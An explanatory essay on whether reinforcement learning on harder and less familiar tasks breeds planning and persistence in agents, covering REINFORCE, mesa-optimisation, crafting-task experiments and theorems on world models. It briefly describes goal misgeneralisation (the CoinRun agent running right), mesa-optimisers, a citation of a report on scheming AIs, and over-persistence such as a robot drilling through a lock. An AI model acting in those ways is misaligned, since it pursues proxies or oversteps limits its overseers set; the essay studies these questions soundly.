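# Does training on harder and harder tasks make learned agents plan and persist?

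## What does it mean to say that training selects for planning or persistence?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers have used RL to train game-playing programs and walking robots, and they now use it heavily on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. As agents improve, developers tend to give them longer, harder and less familiar tasks.

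Some writers on AI safety argue that hard problems favour systems that model their surroundings, think ahead and carry on after a setback, so training on hard problems should produce systems that do these things in general. *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such a system as one that steers towards certain outcomes, "anticipating obstacles, adapting to changing circumstances, and staying focused", whether or not it has human-style feelings. Testing this argument requires a fairly exact idea of what reward does to a network and what would count as planning or persistence in one.

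### What reward does to a network

Imagine a robot whose task is to find a key. It starts at the front door of a four-room building, sees only the room it is in, and can go through doors and open drawers. An attempt scores 1 if the robot is holding the key when time runs out and 0 if it isn't. Once the robot does well in four rooms, its trainers move it to buildings with ten rooms, then forty, then two hundred.

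A neural network controls the robot. The network is a long series of calculations that depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. From what the robot has seen and done so far, it computes a probability for each available action. This rule for choosing actions is the robot's policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. The history matters because a robot that has already emptied the kitchen drawers should behave differently in the kitchen from one that has just arrived.

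Training repeats a short loop. The robot makes an attempt, the scoring rule grades it, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly. The textbook version of the last step is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains step by step. Leaving out refinements, the change to the weights θ after each action is

Δθ = α · G · ∇ ln π(a | h)

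Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gave to action a after history h, G is the total reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. A positive G therefore makes the action more likely, a negative G makes it less likely, and a G of zero changes nothing.

Suppose a single weight governs the robot's choice between the left and right doors at one junction, the key is behind the left door, and α is 0.1. The weight starts at 0, which makes the two doors equally likely. With the usual S-shaped conversion from weight to probability, one successful attempt raises the weight to 0.05 and the chance of turning left from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. After a hundred successes, that chance is roughly 90 per cent.

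The score in this example is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final result. Such a reward is easy to provide, but it is a crude signal. If the robot wandered through a broom cupboard on its way to the key, training reinforces that detour as much as it reinforces taking the stairs. Useful turns are reinforced more than useless ones only over many attempts, because they occur more often in the successful ones. Santana notes that single updates are noisy for a related reason, since the return depends on everything that happens until the attempt ends. Newer methods reduce the noise, for instance by scoring each attempt against a group of attempts at the same task, but they keep the basic loop.

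### Why researchers call it selection

In an ordinary RL set-up, the network never receives the reward. The reward is used in a separate calculation after the attempt is over, which slightly changes the network's weights before the next attempt. In the 2022 essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer therefore argues that it is misleading to explain reward, as people often do, as a biscuit that a dog gets for sitting and sits again to get. Ringer instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, without any dog having been given a biscuit.

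Saying that training selects for planning means that networks with some planning in them scored better, so the weight changes kept and strengthened the planning. It does not imply that the network wants reward. Training also cannot select between two internal mechanisms that earn the same score. Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right, since "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned identical reward throughout training. Similarly, if our key always hung in the room farthest from the entrance, a robot that looks for keys and one that drives to the farthest room would earn the same reward.

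The dog analogy fails in one respect, because natural selection, in biologist Richard Lewontin's standard formulation, needs a population of differing individuals, some of which leave more offspring than others. RL as described above has one network, and the gradient alters it in place. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a population is not essential. On this account, a single changing thing undergoes selection if its features vary, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights, fits this account because weights far from a good setting change a lot, while weights near one hardly move. Arthur concedes that the variation is not random, because the gradient steers it, but replies that selective breeding steers variation too.

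The label seems fair, but the difference matters in practice. A large population may contain an individual with a wholly different strategy, which evolution can build on. Gradient training has to start from the current network, and the algorithm above strengthens only actions that this network took, so a robot that never tries the stairs is never rewarded for trying them.

### Harder, stranger and longer tasks

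A two-hundred-room building differs from a four-room one in several ways at once, and the terms for those differences are easy to blur.

Difficulty here means how rarely the current agent succeeds at a task, so searching forty rooms for a key is hard for a beginner but easy for a robot that finds it nine times in ten. Many experimenters instead use the word for a fixed property of the task. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), for example, grades arithmetic puzzles by the number of inference steps in the solution. Early in training, the tasks rated harder by a fixed measure are usually also the ones the agent fails more often, but this becomes less true as the agent learns.

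Novelty is how much a task differs from those the agent has already trained on, and it can vary separately from difficulty. A small building with sliding doors is new to our robot but may be easy, and the two-hundredth office block with the same floor plan may still be hard. The horizon is the number of dependent steps between the start and the reward, such as crossing the lobby, climbing the stairs, finding the cabinet and opening it. Larger buildings generally have longer horizons, so horizon and difficulty tend to rise together even when an experimenter means to vary only one.

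A curriculum is an ordering of the training tasks, usually from easier to harder. Trainers can write one by hand, as with the sequence from four rooms to two hundred. It can also arise by itself, which researchers call an autocurriculum. If a second robot hid the keys and learned from its own successes, the searches would get harder without anyone scheduling it.

### What the robot might have inside

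"World model" has no settled meaning. Zhu lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and notes that even a plain policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition and proposes separating models that forecast the results of actions from simulators that only generate realistic footage. The lack of a shared definition makes results harder to compare. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look, and an RL researcher by whether it helps an agent perform.

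The sense that matters for agents is the predictive one. A world model here is information inside an agent that suffices to predict what its actions will lead to. It need not be a separate component, and nobody need have designed it. If the robot's network encodes, in whatever form, that the back stairs lead to the archive, that is part of a world model. (Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain one.)

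Planning means choosing an action by evaluating the predicted consequences of several possible courses of action. Having a world model is not enough, since a robot could store the whole floor plan in its weights and never use it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set testable conditions for planning, which require the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates competing plans and picks the best. A robot that has settled on "lobby, stairs, archive" has a plan, but it has searched only if it compared that route with an alternative, such as the lift. The stronger claims about planning are usually claims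 that an agent searches.

Surprise-tracking means noticing that an outcome differed from what the agent expected and changing behaviour accordingly. Suppose a robot has found the stairwell door open on every earlier attempt, but today it is locked. Without surprise-tracking, the robot keeps pushing forward as if it were already on the stairs. Persistence, which may come next, means continuing to work towards the target after the setback, including by a new route such as the lift or the fire escape. Over-persistence means taking this too far, for example by drilling through the lock when the robot could have asked the porter, or by searching all night for a key that is not in the building.

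### Looking like a planner

Planning and well-drilled habit can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Neuroscientists faced this problem with animals and people, and their classic test is outcome devaluation. An animal learns that each of two levers delivers a different flavour of pellet. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness and watch which lever the animal presses when neither delivers anything. An animal that foresees the specific outcome immediately avoids the lever for that flavour, whereas one that acts from habit presses both as before.

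Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, examined a popular replacement for that test. In their simplified version, choice A leads to place a 80 per cent of the time, and choice B leads to place b equally often. One place gives more reward than the other for a while, and then they swap. Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in b by chance and finds a reward there. An agent that knows the layout should choose B next time, and researchers had treated that switch as evidence of planning. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that does no planning and has only learned fixed rules from the last result to the next choice, such as "reward at a, so choose A". The standard analyses classed it as a planner. It also collected more reward than simpler habit learners, so training on such a task would tend to favour it.

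Language models pose the same problem. Earlier researchers had found evidence that Anthropic's model Claude picks a rhyme word in advance and writes the line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, succeeds on the same rhyming task by improvising. The finished couplet does not show whether the model planned or improvised. For this reason, Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside their agent's network and altered them to see whether its moves changed, rather than relying on the agent's good play or its improvement with extra time to compute.

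### Skill and disposition

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A robot may be able to find a way round a locked door but not usually try. "Disposition" here means much the same as "propensity", a tendency that shows across many situations. The argument about hard tasks is mainly about dispositions. It claims that a robot trained on locked doors would not only get better at locked doors, which nobody doubts, but would also keep trying when a lift breaks down or when someone asks it to find a missing invoice.

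Skills and dispositions also relate to success differently. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve σ as ability θ exceeds the difficulty b of the item: P = σ(a(θ − b)), where a sets how steep the curve is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

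P ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

which gives a hill. Success is likely inside a band and falls off on both sides. Persistence plainly has this shape, since the robot that quits at the first locked door and the robot that spends its whole battery on that door both come home without the key.

The researchers wrote deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect the model's tendency and not its lack of ability. Tests of persistence can use the same method. A robot that stops searching a two-hundred-room building may be lost, so we learn more about its persistence if it stops in a building it can easily handle. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark did predict behaviour on held-out tasks, which is some evidence that tendencies can be measured in language models. But the four tendencies in that study were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and readiness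 to answer beyond one's knowledge, and the researchers shifted them by prompting, not training. The later battery covers 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and need for achievement, but has no scale for persistence as such.

### What an experiment has to show

Suppose someone trains the robot on larger and larger buildings, finds that it plans and persists, and concludes that the rising difficulty caused this. That conclusion is correct only if three things are true.

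The trained agent must have the disposition. Showing that it plans requires evidence about its computation as well as its behaviour, and showing that it persists requires evidence from more than one kind of task. A failed search does not prove that the disposition is absent. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the rhyme-planning mechanism in open models two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the original model and did not find it. The paper reports the mechanism as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because a plan could exist in a form that the tools miss.

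The disposition must also have been absent or weaker before that training. Language models may not meet this condition, because they have already learned from a vast amount of human text before any RL begins. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, already planned, though less effectively. Someone who tested only the finished model might have concluded that the later training created the planning rather than refined it.

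Finally, rising difficulty must be the cause, rather than more data, more variety or more computation. Mordig and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of one factor, the order of tasks. They trained modest-sized language models on synthetic reasoning puzzles, presented in either easy-to-hard or random order, with the same number of weight updates, and tested them on longer puzzles than any in training. On one type of arithmetic puzzle with eleven or more steps, Llama 3.2 3B scored 44 per cent before training and 87 per cent after RL with either order. Without the random-order group, the whole gain might have been attributed to the curriculum. The result concerns accuracy, which is a skill, and both groups saw the same range of difficulty, so it leaves open whether harder puzzles would have produced a model that reasons differently.

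For the robot, a fuller design would need at least four training runs, all with the same number of weight updates:

| Training run | Buildings | Order | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1,000, from 4 to 200 rooms | small to large | |
| Shuffled | the same 1,000 | random | order, against Growing |
| Small only | 1,000 different four-room buildings | random | difficulty, against Shuffled |
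| Few | 10, from 4 to 200 rooms | random | variety, against Shuffled |

Even this comparison is not fully controlled. Searching two hundred rooms takes far more steps than searching four, so the experimenter can give two robots the same number of attempts or the same total number of steps, but generally not both.

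## Why might hard and unfamiliar problems favour planners over memorisers?

Training four robots on four sets of buildings is worthwhile only if we have some reason to expect the robots to turn out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one in *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that a system that predicts consequences and searches for a good course of action can cope with many more situations than one with fixed responses, which copes only where those responses happen to fit. A process that keeps whatever succeeds will therefore, they argue, tend to produce systems that predict and search. They support this mostly with examples.

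### From a thermostat to a street map

The simplest example is a thermostat that switches on the heater whenever the thermometer reads below 70°F. It keeps a house warm in all sorts of weather without predicting anything. But if the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, because the thermostat does no surprise-tracking and so can't detect that hours of heating should have changed the reading.

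The next example is an old story about Sphex wasps. A Sphex drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes inside alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was underground. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times, and she was still doing the same thing when he stopped.

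Cognitive scientists have often retold this story as proof that insects run fixed routines. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to an 1879 report and found that the retellings leave out what Fabre wrote next. In a second colony, the wasps changed their routine after a few attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. A third colony behaved like the first. Yudkowsky and Soares do mention the second colony, and their point depends on the contrast. They argue that a wasp that changes her routine behaves as though she had concluded that a failed method would fail again, but they concede that she may only have had slightly more flexible reflexes.

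Later experiments were just as mixed. Keijzer reports that in 1985 Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for their prey and four dropped out for other reasons. The visit can also be useful, since some digger wasps need it to turn round. The wasps therefore illustrate the difference between following a routine and adjusting it, but they are poor evidence that harder surroundings produce wasps that adjust. The closest evidence comes from Walter Teschner, who watched wasps on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide away on their own. One wasp lost her caterpillar six times, then gripped it by the middle and slowed it with her legs, but this was a single wasp with no comparison group.

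The most rigid wasp Fabre studied was also the most persistent. Carrying on after a setback is not a sign of planning if the method never changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, and say they are speculating, that a beaver's brain can hold a broad aim, such as stopping a leak, and picture what adding twigs in a particular place would do. If the first twigs were rotten and snapped, such a beaver could expect similar-looking twigs to snap too and fetch different ones. In their last example, a driver who memorises "sharp left at the gas station" can repeat a trip, but one who learns the street map can work out trips they have never made.

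### The driver in numbers

Suppose a city has 100 places joined by 200 two-way road segments. It has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible trips, counting each direction separately. Suppose also that the average trip covers seven segments, and that a driver who memorises a trip needs one instruction per segment.

A driver who memorises 500 trips has to store about 3,500 instructions and can make 5 per cent of the 9,900 possible trips. Memorising all of them would take roughly 69,300 instructions. A driver who instead learns the 200 segments, and has a method for finding a route through them, can make every trip.

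Now suppose the driver works for a firm with only 20 fixed trips. Memorising them takes 140 instructions, which is less to store than the map, and the driver never has to work out a route. The map takes less storage once there are about 29 trips, but it becomes the better choice only at some higher number, because learning to search it also takes effort.

Suppose, in the same example, that the map reader makes occasional mistakes and completes 90 per cent of trips, familiar or not, while the memoriser completes every known trip and no unknown ones. If a share u of the trips is unfamiliar, the memoriser's success rate is 1 − u, so the map reader earns more reward only when u is above 10 per cent. If the same 500 trips keep coming round, the memoriser earns more reward, and more training on them only gives it more practice.

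The argument therefore depends largely on novelty during training. A map would also help with new trips that appear only after training, but no reward would be left to strengthen it.

### What difficulty adds

A hard task gives planners little advantage over memorisers if it is always the same. A forty-turn drive across town may defeat a beginner, but if the route is the same every day, memorising the turns is enough.

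However, long tasks leave more room for things to go wrong. If each segment has a 1 per cent chance of being closed on a given day, a seven-segment trip runs into at least one closure on about 7 per cent of days, and a forty-segment trip on about 33 per cent. A memorised list of turns fails at the first closed road, whereas the map reader can often find a way round. Closures also multiply the situations a driver might face. With any five of the 200 segments shut, the 9,900 trips become about 25 trillion combinations of trip and closures. Long tasks therefore tend to be unfamiliar too, which is one reason experimenters find it hard to separate length from unfamiliarity.

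The contrast between memoriser and map reader leaves out a third driver, who has neither memorised routes nor a map and takes whichever road points most directly at the destination. This rule of thumb completes all 9,900 trips on a perfect grid of streets, but in a city with a river and two bridges it often leaves the driver stuck at the riverbank. Unfamiliar trips are therefore enough to defeat the memoriser but not necessarily a good rule of thumb, which fails when the right move first leads away from the destination. Many such detours make a task hard in a way that favours looking ahead, but this may not be apparent from the task's length or failure rate.

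### An earlier version from machine learning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a network that itself searches. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system, and calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. Training on noughts and crosses should not produce one, because following a few simple rules is enough to play perfectly. The paper sets out the conditions under which other tasks might produce one.

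The main condition is diversity. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of choosing well in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training supplies a budget of P bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment contains N different tasks, and each needs a completely separate policy. The network can do x bits of choosing for itself while it works on a task, but building that ability uses up f(x) bits of the training budget. Training spreads the remainder over the N tasks, so each task receives

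(P − f(x)) / N + x

Under the model's assumptions, training settles on the x that maximises this sum. As N grows, each task gets less preparation, because training has to divide it among the tasks, but the network still applies all of its search to whichever task is at hand.

The paper leaves f open. Choosing f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, purely for illustration, gives these figures:

| Different tasks (N) | Bits per task from preparation alone | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per task with that search |
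|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With 20 tasks, search adds 1 per cent. With 1,000, it multiplies the total by ten.

Difficulty enters through another of the paper's assumptions, which is that adequate performance on a task takes some minimum number of bits. Call it R. Without search, training can cover all the tasks only if N × R is no larger than P. In the last row of the table, a thousand tasks that need eight bits each require no search, while a thousand that need eighty bits each do. Twenty tasks that need eighty bits each do not. In this model, then, variety and difficulty multiply, and neither is enough by itself when the other is small. (R is a fixed property of the task, not a failure rate.)

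The shakiest assumption is that every task needs its own policy. The driver who heads straight for the destination uses one rule for thousands of trips, and training can devote its whole budget to that rule. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and it is best taken as showing the direction of a pressure but not its strength.

### Compact solutions, and time to run them

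The paper's second argument is about compression and does not depend on novelty. Suppose a network is trained on a single enormous maze. A general procedure for solving mazes is much shorter than a list of every turn in this one. If training favours solutions with short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

How strongly training favours short descriptions therefore matters. Some of the preference comes from deliberate penalties on complexity, and some comes from the networks themselves, which tend to fit simple functions to data even without such penalties. Limited capacity strengthens the preference. A network with room for only 1,000 driving instructions can store about 140 memorised trips, or the entire map with room left for a search method.

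Limited capacity can also work against planners, since a network that is too small or too simple in design cannot run a search at all. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish these two effects in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a lightly revised version of the same argument. A wider range of possible algorithms is more likely to include search, while a tight limit on size favours search over memorisation.

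The remaining condition is enough computation at run time. A search runs while the agent is acting, so a penalty on running time favours rules learned during training. Memory helps because a network that can store intermediate results can spread one calculation over several steps.

Even when all these conditions hold, training may never produce a search algorithm, because gradient training moves in small steps and half a search algorithm may work no better than none. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a little planning must have been useful to mice. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, they argue, so if planning had brought no benefit until it reached human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's.

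That point is fair for animals but applies less well to networks. Hubinger and colleagues explain that evolution shapes a brain indirectly, through DNA, which puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact, while gradient training sets each weight directly and so lacks that pressure.

### Why training might settle for shortcuts

A modern network can have billions of weights, and storing 69,300 driving instructions would take only a small fraction of them. Hubinger and colleagues expected most systems of their time to be collections of finely tuned rules of thumb, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

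One argument is that there are more combinations than any memory could hold, as the 25 trillion cases of trip and closures suggest. This rules out storing an answer for every case, but it doesn't rule out rules of thumb, since each rule can cover millions of cases and a large network can hold many rules. Someone with enough rules of the form "from here, for anywhere north of the river, turn right" has something close to a map, even without ever comparing two routes. The other argument relies on the preference for simple functions. But heading towards the destination is simpler than searching, so this preference favours search only where simple rules fail.

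Search can also be slow. With three choices at each junction, seven junctions give 2,187 possible sequences of turns, and fourteen give nearly 4.8 million. An agent that worked through them all before moving would lose to one that acted at once on a decent rule. But a driver can avoid most of this work by marking off each place on the map once they have found a way to it. They then never have to consider more than the 200 segments, however long the trip. A system can also memorise its common trips and search only for the rare ones. The slowness of search is therefore more a reason to expect a mixture of memory and search than to expect no search at all.

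Hubinger and colleagues point to chess and Go, where the best programs combined learned judgement with a search through possible moves. These programs show that search can be worth the extra computation on hard, branching problems, but not that training creates it, because programmers wrote the search by hand. A built-in search also reduces how much the network would gain from learning its own.

Another difficulty is that developers often reward agents for short-term results, because final results take a long time to arrive. An agent can usually score well on short-term feedback with something simpler than long-term planning. Suppose a taxi firm trains an agent to drive by scoring each turn on whether it brought the car closer to the destination. Heading straight for the destination scores well until a river blocks the way, and gradient training would normally find that rule long before it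 found anything like a route planner.

Quick feedback can still favour planning if whoever gives it has already looked ahead. An instructor with a map could immediately mark each turn as on or off the best route, and a learner could not score well on unfamiliar trips without something like a map. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a related distinction between long training episodes and short ones aimed at inducing long-term optimisation. The alternative is to reward the learner only for arriving, which removes the incentive to look good at each turn but gives a much cruder signal.

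### A test with crafting recipes

This reasoning depends on the premise that planning helps more on harder tasks. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, tested that premise with language models they had trained from random weights, so the models could not have already learned to plan from internet text.

The tasks resemble crafting in a video game. A model receives a list of materials, some of them useless, and has to make a target item within twenty steps. The target may need two ingredients that are not on the list, and each of those may need other ingredients. A task counts as short if it takes one to five steps, middle if it takes six to eight, and long if it takes nine or more. The test tasks use new combinations of familiar items.

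One set of models learned from demonstrations that gave only the next action. Another set learned from demonstrations that included written world modelling before each action: stating the target, recalling its recipe, checking which ingredients were missing and finding the recipes for those. Adding the world modelling raised the success rate on short tasks from 89.5 to 98.9 per cent. It raised the rate by 39.3 percentage points on medium-length tasks and by 45.8 points on long ones.

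Part of that widening is a ceiling effect, because the short tasks left only 10.5 points to gain. The absolute gap is still the relevant figure for an argument about reward, since it measures how much more often the planning model would be rewarded, and it was nearly five times as large on long tasks as on short ones. Direct answering did reach high scores sooner on tasks like those in its training data, but it levelled off at a lower score on the test tasks.

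The result supports the premise, with some reservations. The written-out demonstrations spelled out recipes that the others left implicit, and they gave the model more text in which to calculate, so the benefit may not come from planning alone. In the paper's printed example, the model works back from the target along a single route and never compares it with another, so it plans but does little searching. The researchers also supplied the planning format, so the comparison shows that planning would earn more reward on longer tasks, but not that reward would lead a model to start planning.

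Men and colleagues also varied the length of the training tasks. Models trained only on short tasks solved 93.1 per cent of short test tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but 0.8 per cent of middle-length tasks and none of the long ones. Training on all the short and middle-length tasks plus 5 per cent of the long ones raised the figure for long tasks to 11.5 per cent, and including half of the long ones raised it to 78.5 per cent. In this respect the models were unlike the driver in the analogy, who knows every street, can search a map, and so should manage long trips after practising only short ones. Knowing each step and how to chain a few of them did not give these models a general ability to plan, and they needed examples of roughly the full length.

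In a further experiment, the researchers did use reward, applying RL to models whose earlier training had mixed demonstrations of worked-out plans with demonstrations of direct, mostly poor choices. They rewarded the models only for making the target item. When the two kinds of demonstration were equally common, RL on long tasks raised the average success rate across all three task lengths from 26.1 to 38.5 per cent. When poor demonstrations outnumbered good ones two to one, RL on long tasks lowered it from 15.2 to 13.6 per cent, while RL on short tasks raised it to 22.6 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that RL favours whichever learned pattern earns more reward, but a single score at the end of a long attempt cannot separate the good actions from the bad.

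The successful runs are the closest the study comes to showing that reward selects for planning. But the demonstrations that included planning also contained the correct moves, while those that gave a move directly contained poor ones. RL may therefore have strengthened the correct moves, and the planning text with them, because the two had always appeared together.

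## Must an agent that can reach many goals contain a world model?

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of many-step goals, an outsider can work out the probabilities that govern its environment from its choices alone, to within a known error. The agent may still use a large stock of rules of thumb instead of looking ahead, but together those rules must contain the information that a world model would.

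### The environment and the goals

The proof covers a simple kind of environment called a controlled Markov process, which has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state s, action a and next state s′, there is a fixed probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. For the robot that hunts for keys, P might be the chance that a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it.

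The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. Each sub-goal concerns a state or an action and is due now, at the next step or eventually. For example, "Get to the kitchen, then clean it, then return to the charger" has depth 3. A goal may also offer alternative sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen and the living room in either order, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Depth is not quite the same as horizon, because a sub-goal due "eventually" can take any number of steps.

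Richens and colleagues measure the agent against the best possible agent in the same environment. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(success for this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success for the best agent)

If the best agent reaches a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 54 per cent of the time. So a goal does not affect δ merely because even the best agent rarely reaches it. The theorem requires many goals and deep ones, but they need not be goals at which agents usually fail.

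### How a choice gives away a probability

Suppose someone wants to learn how often the sticky door opens, and can do so only by setting the robot goals and watching its first move. They tell the robot to raise one arm and then push the door ten times. The robot meets the goal if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most k times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than k times.

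The robot has to raise an arm before it has pushed anything, and the arm commits it to one alternative. After that it can only keep going back to the door, and chance decides the count. The best it can do is to raise the arm that goes with the likelier count. If the door in fact opens 70 per cent of the time, the choices look like this:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best agent picks | Agent with δ = 0.5 may pick |
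|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than k | more than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than k | either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most k | either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most k | at most k |

As k rises, the best agent switches from one alternative to the other at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The switch always comes at the median number of openings, which is within one of the number of pushes times P. A weaker agent may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close in probability. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8. More pushes narrow this spread because the number of openings then varies less relative to its average.

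Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the full set of probabilities. The theorem assumes an agent competent at all of the astronomically many goals up to depth n. But the proof uses only these either-or goals, so competence at that small family would be enough.

### How accurate the model must be

For an estimate P̂ obtained in this way, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

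Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and raising an arm uses one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a door that opens half the time, the formula gives:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The first row guarantees nothing, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound starts to mean something at depth 4. From there, halving the error takes about four times the depth. A high failure rate does less damage than one might expect, because an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one needs about twice the depth to be pinned down equally well. (These are worst cases. For deep goals and a very small δ, the paper also derives an error that shrinks faster,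 roughly in proportion to 1/n.)

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a road is closed on 1 per cent of days, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.02, so an agent could treat closures as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The bound is smaller than the probability itself only from depth 200. Competence at moderately deep goals therefore guarantees a fairly accurate model of what usually happens, but much less accuracy about the unusual setbacks that matter for persistence.

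### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem in the paper concerns agents that only have to reach a goal in the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. If the lift reaches the archive more often than the stairs do, the robot should take the lift, whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10.

Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect one-step choices put no limit on any of the probabilities. Imagine a building in which all the robot's actions have exactly the same effect. Every action is then equally good for every one-step goal, so any pattern of choices is perfect, whether a given result follows 1 per cent of the time or 99. Someone who sees only the choices cannot rule out such a building, and so cannot rule out any value of P.

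A one-step agent may still have a world model. The theorem shows only that the agent's success is not evidence of one. Feedback at every step does not necessarily remove the need for a model either, since the feedback may come from an instructor who has looked ahead.

### A test on imperfect agents

Real agents are unlikely to keep to one failure rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke this assumption. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on experience from taking random actions in it for 500 to 10,000 steps. For each number of steps, they trained ten agents, each on different experience. The extraction procedure, a simplified version of the one in the proof, used only the agents' choices.

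At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities, with an average error for goals of depth 50 of 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 4 per cent.

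Deeper questions helped much less once what the agent didn't know limited accuracy. For agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

These agents were built to estimate the probabilities from experience and plan with those estimates, so they contained a world model from the start. The experiment shows that the extraction method works even when an agent's performance is uneven, but it does not test whether an agent without a built-in model would learn one from reward.

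### When the environment changes

The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier considered the same goal in a changed environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and must make good decisions there without first experimenting. They prove that an agent able to cope with a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables affect which and how strongly, including variables the agent never sees.

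The proof again relies on finding the point at which a choice flips. Suppose one change to the ward makes drug A the better prescription and another makes drug B better. If the first change is applied with probability q and the second otherwise, the best prescription switches from B to A at some critical value of q, which depends on the probabilities linking treatments, diseases and symptoms. Each switch gives an equation, and enough equations determine the whole causal structure behind the outcome. With a perfect agent, this method recovers the structure exactly in almost all environments. With an agent that falls slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after a change.

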